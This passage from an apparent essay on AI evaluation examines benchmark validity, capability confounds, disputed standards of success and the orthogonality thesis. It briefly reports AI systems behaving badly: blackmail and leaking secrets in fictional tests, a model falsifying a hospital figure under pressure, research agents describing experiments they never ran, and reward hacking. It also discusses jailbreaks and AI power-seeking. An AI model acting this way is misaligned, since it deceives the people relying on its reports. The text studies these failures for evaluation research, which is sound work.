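An experiment in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain this. The researchers collected 13 open models' answers to five benchmarks of harmful requests, then scored the answers to each benchmark with all five scoring methods. Changing the scoring method usually moved the results more than changing the requests, though they call this suggestive because the sample is small. In the most extreme case, one benchmark's own scoring method labeled about 97 percent of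 answers unsafe, while another's labeled only about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe. The first method counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the second requires specific harmful details.

They also checked convergent and discriminant validity for ten kinds of harm. The table shows four of them.

| Kind of harm | Agreement with the same harm on other benchmarks | Agreement with other harms on the same benchmark |
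|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A good test should have a higher number in the first column than in the second. Four of the ten kinds of harm met this standard, all by small margins. For privacy, a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the kind of harm. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out that safety concepts depend on values and context, so even well-built tests may rank models differently because their designers mean different things by "privacy".

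Even a single safety benchmark can measure several traits at once. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a public ranking that combines several safety datasets. Three of its four datasets about harmful requests were too easy to distinguish between models, which passed more than 90 percent of the items on average. The fourth, HarmBench, includes direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted works. Assuming three separate traits predicted the results of 81 models much better than assuming one. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because a model can reproduce a song only if it has memorized the words, so a model that hasn't can pass without refusing.

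### High scores without the right skill

Some scoring rules reward a model for ignoring the question. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches.

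About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe is therefore right 52.7 percent of the time and catches every unsafe record, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

That beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97 percent of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but its F1 score was only 0.702.

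The correlation with capability also depended on the metric. Across 20 models, the F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. TruthfulQA shows a similar effect. Its correlation with capability was 0.812 on multiple-choice questions, but fell to 0.328 when Ren and colleagues had models write their own answers and scored only whether these were true. It rose to 0.729 when the answers also had to be informative, which ruled out replies such as "I have no comment" that are never false.

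A flaw in the test material can also make a high score easy to get. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines a benchmark that pairs a request with a photograph and asks whether the situation is safe. The photographs of unsafe scenes tended to be larger files. A rule that calls a scene unsafe if its photograph is more than 640 pixels on its longest side got 82.3 percent right without using anything the picture shows. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4 percent. A score of 82 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes danger, though the result doesn't show that any of the models used the size of the photographs. On a corrected set of photographs, the rule did no better than chance and Claude Opus 5.5 got 92 percent.

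A perfect safety score may come from filters outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because their developers' filters blocked the harmful requests before they reached the models. This benefits people who use the models through those services, but the scores do not measure how the models would respond without the filters.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues audited, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on graduate-level science questions, had the best safety score of the 18 models they compared. It may have refused most of the tasks or been bad at them.

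### Knowing a norm and acting on it

ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why ETHICS scores rise with capability and the other two don't. It is the distinction between competence and propensity, applied to morality. They also warn that, without measurements, distinctions like this "should never be relied upon or taken seriously".

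Their own figures support the warning. All five parts of ETHICS test moral knowledge, but the correlation with capability was 0.750 for questions about well-being and 0.388, just below their threshold for a low correlation, for questions about duties. Tests of propensity vary at least as much. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents turn to dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their scores on LMArena, a ranking based on human preferences.

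The distinction is unreliable partly because showing a propensity can take skill. To flatter a user by repeating their opinion, a model must work out what that opinion is. A weak model may therefore look independent because it failed to do so, which would help explain why sycophancy gets worse as capability rises.

A better test measures knowledge and action in the same situation. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to record the average wait in the emergency room. The wait was 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if it is under 30, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, considered the situation as an outsider, it consistently said Dana should enter the true figure. When it was prompted to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

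Across the scenarios used to measure this gap, the model did what it had judged to be wrong about one time in five, and less often in versions of the same scenarios without the pressure. Some of the gap could come from haste, because the model could reason before judging Dana but had to act by giving a single letter. The versions without pressure had the same difference in format, though, so haste alone doesn't explain why pressure made the gap larger.

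The most useful comparison was between two models built on the same Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's version had the gap, but the version that the research institute Ai2 trained further with its own method, Tulu 3, had no detectable gap. Both had the same initial training, so the difference must come from what their developers did afterward.

Getting a model to act on its judgment makes it safer only if that judgment is good. Having the model reason about the stakes before acting moved its choices closer to its judgment. But in scenarios where following a written rule would hurt someone who wasn't there, the same reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule.

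A model can also recognize a danger but fail to mention it in an ordinary answer. Barrios and Barrios showed two small models a photograph taken from a railroad track. When asked to rate the danger, both models rated the scene as riskier than one photographed from above a rail yard. But when asked only which camera settings to use for moving trains, both explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between what models know and what they do grows when they act on their own, and that models with good scores for moral judgment can still act destructively under pressure.

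### What a high or low correlation can show

A safety test that correlates highly with capability may still measure something besides capability. In the "contingent" world described earlier, separate abilities rise together because developers improve all of them, so moral knowledge could track mathematical skill without being the same thing.

Greater capability may actually make a model safer in some ways. A model that knows more medicine will recommend fewer dangerous doses by accident. Ren and colleagues accept this and conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that don't go away as models become more capable. That is sensible advice about where to work, but it doesn't show that the test measures the wrong thing.

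Medical knowledge that helps a model give safe advice could also help someone choose a lethal dose. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but that we might still judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon. To decide whether a more capable model is safer overall, we have to weigh fewer accidents against worse misuse. Most benchmarks give little help with this. Of the 210 they reviewed, 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, in which a rude answer and a recipe for poison can count the same.

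Low correlations are also easy to misread. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have no correlation with capability, but it would measure nothing. Luck affects scores on real tests too. Suppose a safety test's true correlation with capability is 0.8, but the test is so noisy that two runs of it correlate at only 0.25. The noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, so researchers would see a correlation of 0.4 and might conclude that the test was fairly independent of capability. Tests that nearly every model passes have the same problem, because the small remaining differences in scores are largely luck.

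The choice of models can matter even more. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how well models cleared safe records on R-Judge and how well they avoided harmful tasks on AgentHarm. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

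The pattern was similar in tests of whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened the correlation to −0.16, though the change was small enough to be due to chance.

*Safetywashing* had a larger sample than most of these comparisons, but it included only open models from 2024 or earlier. Its main finding about ethics tests has held up well. Desai and colleagues also included closed models, and their results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

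### Subtracting capability

A natural next step is to remove the effect of capability and see what is left. A *partial correlation* does this by comparing two scores after subtracting what capability predicts about each. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between an ethics test and good behavior, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

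Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the ethics test and 0.5 with good behavior. If the test and good behavior have a correlation of 0.4, their partial correlation controlling for capability is zero, so adding the test score doesn't improve a prediction of behavior based on capability. If their correlation is 0.6, the partial correlation is about 0.38, and adding the score does improve the prediction.

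Wang and colleagues used this method with a capability score based on MMLU and graduate-level science questions. Most of the partial correlations were too uncertain to interpret, because a sample of about 20 models is only large enough to reliably detect correlations of about 0.62 or more. The strongest result was a partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeed. This is good evidence of convergent validity, because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, but it doesn't show that either test measures safety in general.

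The calculation removes only the capability that the researchers measured. In the example with a partial correlation of zero, suppose the capability score has a correlation of 0.8 with real capability. The two measured correlations with capability would then be 0.64 and 0.4, and the partial correlation would be about 0.20. The ethics test would seem to add information beyond capability, even though it is only picking up capability that the other tests missed. Knowledge tests like MMLU are especially likely to miss skill at planning and using tools, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

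Controlling for general capability can also remove too much. If moral knowledge makes models behave better but rises almost in step with capability, controlling for capability will also remove most of the variation in moral knowledge. The partial correlation between moral knowledge and behavior could then be close to zero or very uncertain, even though the knowledge improved the behavior.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks and 0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlations shrank to −0.03 and 0.23. They conclude that general language ability alone doesn't explain the differences in safety. But subtracting each model's average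 also removes the overall differences in capability between models, so the result is little evidence about whether more capable models are safer. It shows only that a model isn't much safer in the languages where its accuracy is higher than those averages would predict.

Desai and colleagues didn't subtract capability, which they name as a limitation. They suggest removing the first principal component of all their benchmarks. This would be worth trying, but that component would include whatever the safety tests share with the capability tests, so removing it could also remove some real safety differences.

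Comparing two versions of one model, like the two built on Llama-3.1, avoids much of this difficulty. Further training can still change capability, so a careful tester would measure that too. If the two versions are equally capable, people who agree that one behaves better can also agree that the extra training changed the model's behavior.

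## Tasks whose standard of success is disputed

When retraining changes a model's behavior, people may disagree about whether the model has improved. They may agree on the right answers but not on how bad a wrong one is. They may agree that accuracy and clear presentation both make a report good, but not on how much each matters. Or they may disagree about what good work is, as researchers often do about each other's papers. More data can largely settle how bad an error is, but it helps much less when people disagree about what makes research good.

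### How much an error costs

Suppose two models take a history quiz whose answers nobody disputes. P gets 60 percent of the questions right and 24 percent wrong, and leaves the rest blank. Q gets 50 percent right and only 2 percent wrong. If each wrong answer cancels out $k$ right ones, a model that gets $r$ percent right and $w$ percent wrong scores

$$r - kw$$

P scores $60-24k$ and Q scores $50-2k$, so they tie when $k$ is 10/22, or about 0.45.

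| Cost of an error, in right answers | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 36 | 48 |
| 4 | −36 | 42 |

Someone playing a pub quiz loses nothing by guessing and would choose P. Someone writing a textbook might choose Q, because a confident mistake could end up in print. The two people can agree on every number in the table and still want different models.

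The penalty $k$ for an error also determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, a guess gains $p-k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$. That threshold is 20 percent when an error cancels a quarter of a right answer, and 80 percent when it cancels four. P may just be guessing more freely than Q, so a fairer test would tell both models the penalty beforehand. If P then withheld its least confident answers and ended up with 52 percent right and 1 percent wrong, it would beat Q whatever the penalty. But if P can't distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers, it lacks a skill that Q seems to have.

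In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scored models on 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Each wrong answer cancelled one right answer. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 percent right but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it made fewer errors. It was wrong on about 31 percent of the questions and GPT-5 on about 49 percent, so GPT-5 was the better of the two only if an error matters less than about a sixth as much as a right answer.

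Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that declined every question would therefore have come fourth. That ranking suits people who would act on every answer without checking it, but not people who can easily check answers and just want suggestions.

The newest models answer many more questions correctly, but they still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate", the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. It is wrong on about 12 percent of all questions, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is only 4 percent.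 A model that guessed as rarely as Argon and got 60 percent right would be wrong on 1.6 percent of all questions. It would score higher than Fable if each wrong answer lost more than about 1.8 points and each right answer earned one.

A low hallucination rate says little about knowledge by itself. One of the lowest rates, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Sometimes one model is better than another however heavily errors count. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Astra therefore gave fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones, so it is better on these questions for both a pub quiz and a textbook.

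A formula can also set a penalty that nobody would choose deliberately. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10 percent in its overall Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent. If a model gets half of all questions right, answering another 1 percent of questions incorrectly raises its hallucination rate by 2 points. If it gets 80 percent right, the rate rises by 5 points. The index therefore penalizes the more knowledgeable model two and a half times as much for the same increase in errors, which someone who relies on the answers would have no obvious reason to want.

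### Agreed parts, disputed weights

Most professional work has no answer key. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Experts in each occupation compared work by seven models with a professional's, without being told which was which. They judged 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as the professional's, the highest share for any of the models. Claude was especially good at formatting and layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. A company that puts everything into its own template might therefore reasonably have preferred GPT-5.

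Changing the weights can also reverse the order of current models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but Claude led by 62 to 59 on a separate index for coding agents.

Evaluators sometimes avoid deciding how much each criterion should count by requiring all of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer questions about long professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September, at 33.2 percent. If each task has 13 criteria and a model meets each of them 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 13 in about 34 percent of tasks. A model that scores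 a third may therefore get nearly everything right. This rule suits a contract in which one missing clause makes the rest worthless, but it is far too harsh for a summary that leaves out a minor point.

Asking people which answer they prefer leaves the weights to them, and they may not know what their weights are. On LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. In 2024, the team that ran it estimated how much style affected the votes. Their model gave the probability that A beats B as

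$$\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is the effect of style. Style included the length of an answer and its use of headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the ranking, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini moved down.

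Adjusting for length helps if voters are mistaking length for quality. But some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and the adjustment removes part of that advantage too. Choosing the size of the adjustment requires judging how much of an answer's length is style and how much is substance, which is part of what people disagree about.

Weighting harms requires both facts and value judgments. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a type of request by how often people make that request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05 percent of queries concerned self-harm and 6 percent concerned sexual content. At these rates, the model would fail to refuse about one self-harm request in every 90,000 queries and one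 request for sexual content in every 110. Anyone can check these frequencies, but deciding whether one harmful answer about self-harm is worse than 800 sexual ones requires a value judgment. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their grades.

### Code that passes its tests

Code can be judged by whether it passes its tests or by whether it is ready to merge, meaning ready to be added to the project, and these standards can give different results. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them by giving 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to merge. Common problems included missing documentation and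 too few new tests. The reviewers estimated that code that passed would need another 26 minutes of work on average.

The model and its code were the same under both standards. The missing documentation matters to someone who has to maintain the project for ten years, but someone who wants a script to use once can ignore it.

Newer benchmarks are designed to measure the broader standard directly. FrontierCode grades code by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56 percent on version 1.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 51 percent, according to Artificial Analysis. Current models can therefore meet a maintainer's standard about half the time on these tasks. But maintainers' standards also differ, so one may reject code that another would merge.

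### What it means when raters agree

Evaluators often check a disputed standard by measuring how often raters agree. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations and criteria that physicians wrote for judging the answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other between 55 and 75 percent of the time about whether an answer met a criterion, and that a model grader agreed with them about as often. In the paper's own count, the physicians were unanimous in 77.5 percent of 29,511 cases.

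The physicians agreed only about 13 percentage points more often than they would have by chance. They said that an answer met the criterion 77 percent of the time, and two physicians saying yes at random at that rate would agree about 65 percent of the time. The comparison uses two physicians because most cases had only two raters.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they are, accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent. They attribute the other 81.8 percent to the particular case, and mostly treat it as inconsistency between raters. But part of it must come from real differences between answers, since some met the criteria and some didn't.

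Their most useful result is that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. When the medical question itself had no settled answer, the odds barely changed. For example, if a question about a painkiller doesn't mention whether the patient is pregnant, two physicians with the same standard might assume different things and reach different verdicts. An apparent dispute about good medical advice can therefore be a dispute about the facts of the case, which a better question would resolve. However, missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would reduce disagreement only a little.

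Raters of professional work agree about as often. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed 71 percent of the time and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three language models to judge the same kind of task, and pairs of them gave identical verdicts 72 to 77 percent of the time. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 percent, though with so few comparisons the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 points.

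High agreement among judges doesn't show that their standard is right. If every judge likes long answers, they will agree with each other more often, and a model that has learned to imitate them will agree with them too. Low agreement could come from carelessness or from lasting differences in values. Having the same people rate the same work again a month later could distinguish the two. People with different values should repeat their own verdicts, while careless raters will often contradict themselves.

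### When people disagree about what good work is

In research, the standard of success is often disputed. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review some of the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and that a second run of the process would have rejected around half of the accepted papers.

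Kirgis and colleagues tried to get more reliable verdicts by choosing better-informed judges. They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests.

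The rejections are convincing, even though these judges knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have favored their own approach to the question. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which is a bad argument whatever one values in research. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. An agent that can choose among standards may settle on the most lenient one. Both agents gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts.

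The researchers agreed that the agents had failed but disagreed about whether they lacked creativity, had poor judgment, or were stuck on their early conclusions. They attribute this disagreement to a lack of consensus about what these terms mean.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing only necessary conditions. Scientists at US national laboratories each chose a way to follow up on an existing paper and listed the conditions that any acceptable follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Almost any paper would fail a long enough list of conditions, but 114 of these also failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. Scientists who disagree about what makes a paper important can still agree to reject one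 with invented experiments. The method is less useful for identifying good papers, because a paper can meet every necessary condition and still be dull.

### Contested and thick concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some disagreements of this kind can be reasonable even though they will never end. He called ideas such as art and democracy *essentially contested concepts*. People use them to praise a complex achievement, and can reasonably differ about which parts of it matter most. Gallie imagined a bowling competition in which the champions are the team that plays best, rather than the team with the most points. One team's supporters admire speed and another's admire accuracy, and each group tries to convince the other that its team plays the game as it should be played.

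People who disagree about what counts as success may be talking past each other, and defining their terms can help. Two people comparing chatbots at home would probably stop arguing if one said "fast" and the other said "accurate". This works less well when people have to make a decision together. Conference reviewers have to decide which papers to accept, so they will still disagree about what deserves a place even after they have all defined their terms.

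People dispute what "capable" means for some tasks but not for others, such as multiplying two numbers. Gallie's description of contested concepts fits a task better the more that task involves deciding what is worth doing.

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates something. "Cruel", for example, describes an action and condemns it. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that intelligence is thick too, since calling behavior intelligent involves judging which behavior is desirable. The paper traces this through definitions of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", while a test proposed by Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. An excellent automated accountant with no body could do well by the first definition but would fail the second.

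In *Making Intelligence* (2023), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li similarly compare machine-learning benchmarks with IQ tests and argue that values enter the design of both, so designers should document their choices instead of trying to be neutral. For example, when Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford–Binet IQ test in 1937, they dropped a few trial questions that showed large differences between the sexes because they considered those questions probably unfair. Their decision was reasonable, but they couldn't have reached it from the test answers alone.

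GDPval made choices like this too. It selected industries by their share of the US economy, then mostly digital occupations by the total wages they pay. Unpaid care for a sick relative therefore doesn't count, however much skill it takes.

If the descriptive side of a thick concept can be separated from its evaluative side, a tester can measure the first and leave the evaluation to the reader. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, doubt that the two can be separated, because someone who doesn't share the values behind a word may be unable to tell which new cases it covers. GDPval's automated grader is some evidence that they can. It predicted experts' preferences almost as well as another expert could, presumably without caring whether the work was good. But its designers trained it to imitate those experts, so it could apply their standard only after many people who did care had supplied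 examples.

### Objective answers to value-laden questions

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a *mixed claim* if it is about causes or statistics but one of its terms presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because we have to decide what well-being is before we can test the claim. "More training makes a model better at medical advice" is also a mixed claim.

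Alexandrova argues that mixed claims can still be objective, and that researchers should state the value judgments openly, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people affected if they are. Once a standard is explicit, whether a model meets it is a question of fact. Someone who thinks GDPval gives too much weight to appearance can still accept that Claude Opus 4.1 did best under its rules. *Unsocial Intelligence* likewise accepts that people can adopt a standard for comparing systems without believing it is the only correct one.

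This is a good reply to the objection that value judgments make a measurement arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a particular standard should guide decisions. Published standards also tend to gain influence beyond their original purpose. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes proposals that begin by calling only for a common language and end by recommending which abilities AI should have. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, so the choice of a standard can affect which systems they build. An explicit standard can also be vague. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets HealthBench's written criteria.

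### Reporting results when people disagree

The simplest remedy is to name the standard with the score. "Experts judged 47.6 percent of its work at least as good as a professional's" is more informative than "it is nearly as capable as a professional", and people with different values can check it. But it doesn't show how the model would do by anyone else's standard. If two experts disagree 29 percent of the time, the verdict on a single piece of work also depends on which expert judges it, although the average over many pieces will be steadier.

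Testers can also ask a model to meet rival standards in turn, much as they can assign it opposite goals. Patwardhan and colleagues did something close to this when they told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by looking at images of its finished pages. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. So GPT-5 had done worse partly because it hadn't been checking how its work looked. But the agents in the research experiment couldn't meet NeurIPS standards even though they knew reviewers would judge their papers by them.

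Testing whether a model can meet different standards on request comes closest to measuring competence apart from any one person's values, because a model that can write both a brief report and a thorough one is useful to people who want either. The test doesn't cover what the model does when nobody specifies a standard, which is what most users will get. It also works only for standards that people can put into words or show with examples, and many editors can recognize good writing without being able to explain it.

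Another option is to score component skills separately. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis gives separate ratings for analysis, presentation and overall quality. Gemini 4 Carbon rated 126 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon overall, 293 points higher on presentation and 120 points higher on analysis. On the usual scale for such ratings, Carbon would win about 84 percent of comparisons on presentation and about 67 percent on analysis. A reader who cares only about analysis can see that Carbon improved there too, though by much less than in presentation.

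Component scores don't measure how well an agent decides which components matter. The automated reviews in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues identified many of the same faults as the human experts. But they listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally important. An agent could do well at finding faults, running experiments and writing code, and still spend six days on the wrong problem. In open-ended work, deciding how much each component matters is part of the task, so a tester who leaves that decision entirely to the reader misses part of the agent's competence.

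The most cautious remedy is to rank two models only when all the standards under consideration agree. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol on factual questions, however heavily errors are penalized. But the rule leaves many pairs unranked, including P and Q, as well as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 if appearance and accuracy are separate standards. Leaving them unranked reflects the disagreement accurately, but it doesn't help a company that can pay for only one model.

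## What arguments about AI risk need capability to mean

People who worry about future AI argue that a machine could be far more capable than humans and still have terrible goals. This argument needs a sense of "capable" that doesn't depend on whether the machine's goals are good. A company can choose between two models by testing both on its own work, but people making this argument can't do that, because they are comparing humanity with machines that nobody has built and whose goals nobody knows.

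### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of nearly any intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy.

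Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". This is narrower than what some philosophers call rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

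On this reading, the thesis is close to true by definition, because if intelligence is only skill at finding means to a goal, having a particular goal can't make a system less intelligent. A route planner that finds the fastest way to a hospital is just as good at finding the fastest way to a bank that its user intends to rob.

The definition still leaves the thesis open to challenge. Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that one could undermine it by showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain skills. For example, perhaps only an agent that enjoys discovery for its own sake could master physics.

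*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That explains why animals' abilities fit their needs, but it doesn't show that a machine trained in another way must have similar values. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to maximize almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose from an equally wide range of rewards when training systems with much broader abilities.

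The orthogonality thesis is a much stronger claim if intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, as *Unsocial Intelligence* suggested it might. It would then mean that a mind could be superb at judging goals and still devote itself to counting sand. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids this by calling the questioning of goals wisdom instead of intelligence, and accepts that if intelligence implied wisdom, the thesis would be false. This distinction protects the thesis but leaves open whether the machines people build will have one ability or both.

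The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so even if it is true, it gives limited support to a prediction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the weak claim that a hostile AI is possible, then reason as if they had shown something stronger. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a more modest use of the thesis. Training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. So if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident that a system won't seek it before we release that system.

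### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect, and people couldn't control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Such machines therefore threaten humanity's existence.

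They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes meaning between them. The first premise relies on *general intelligence*, the kind people have. Bostrom later defined a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and thinking about ethics is one of those domains. The second premise relies on *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

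Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could think about this goal and give it up, so a mind that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo already plays the board game Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the game. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare the two cases to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

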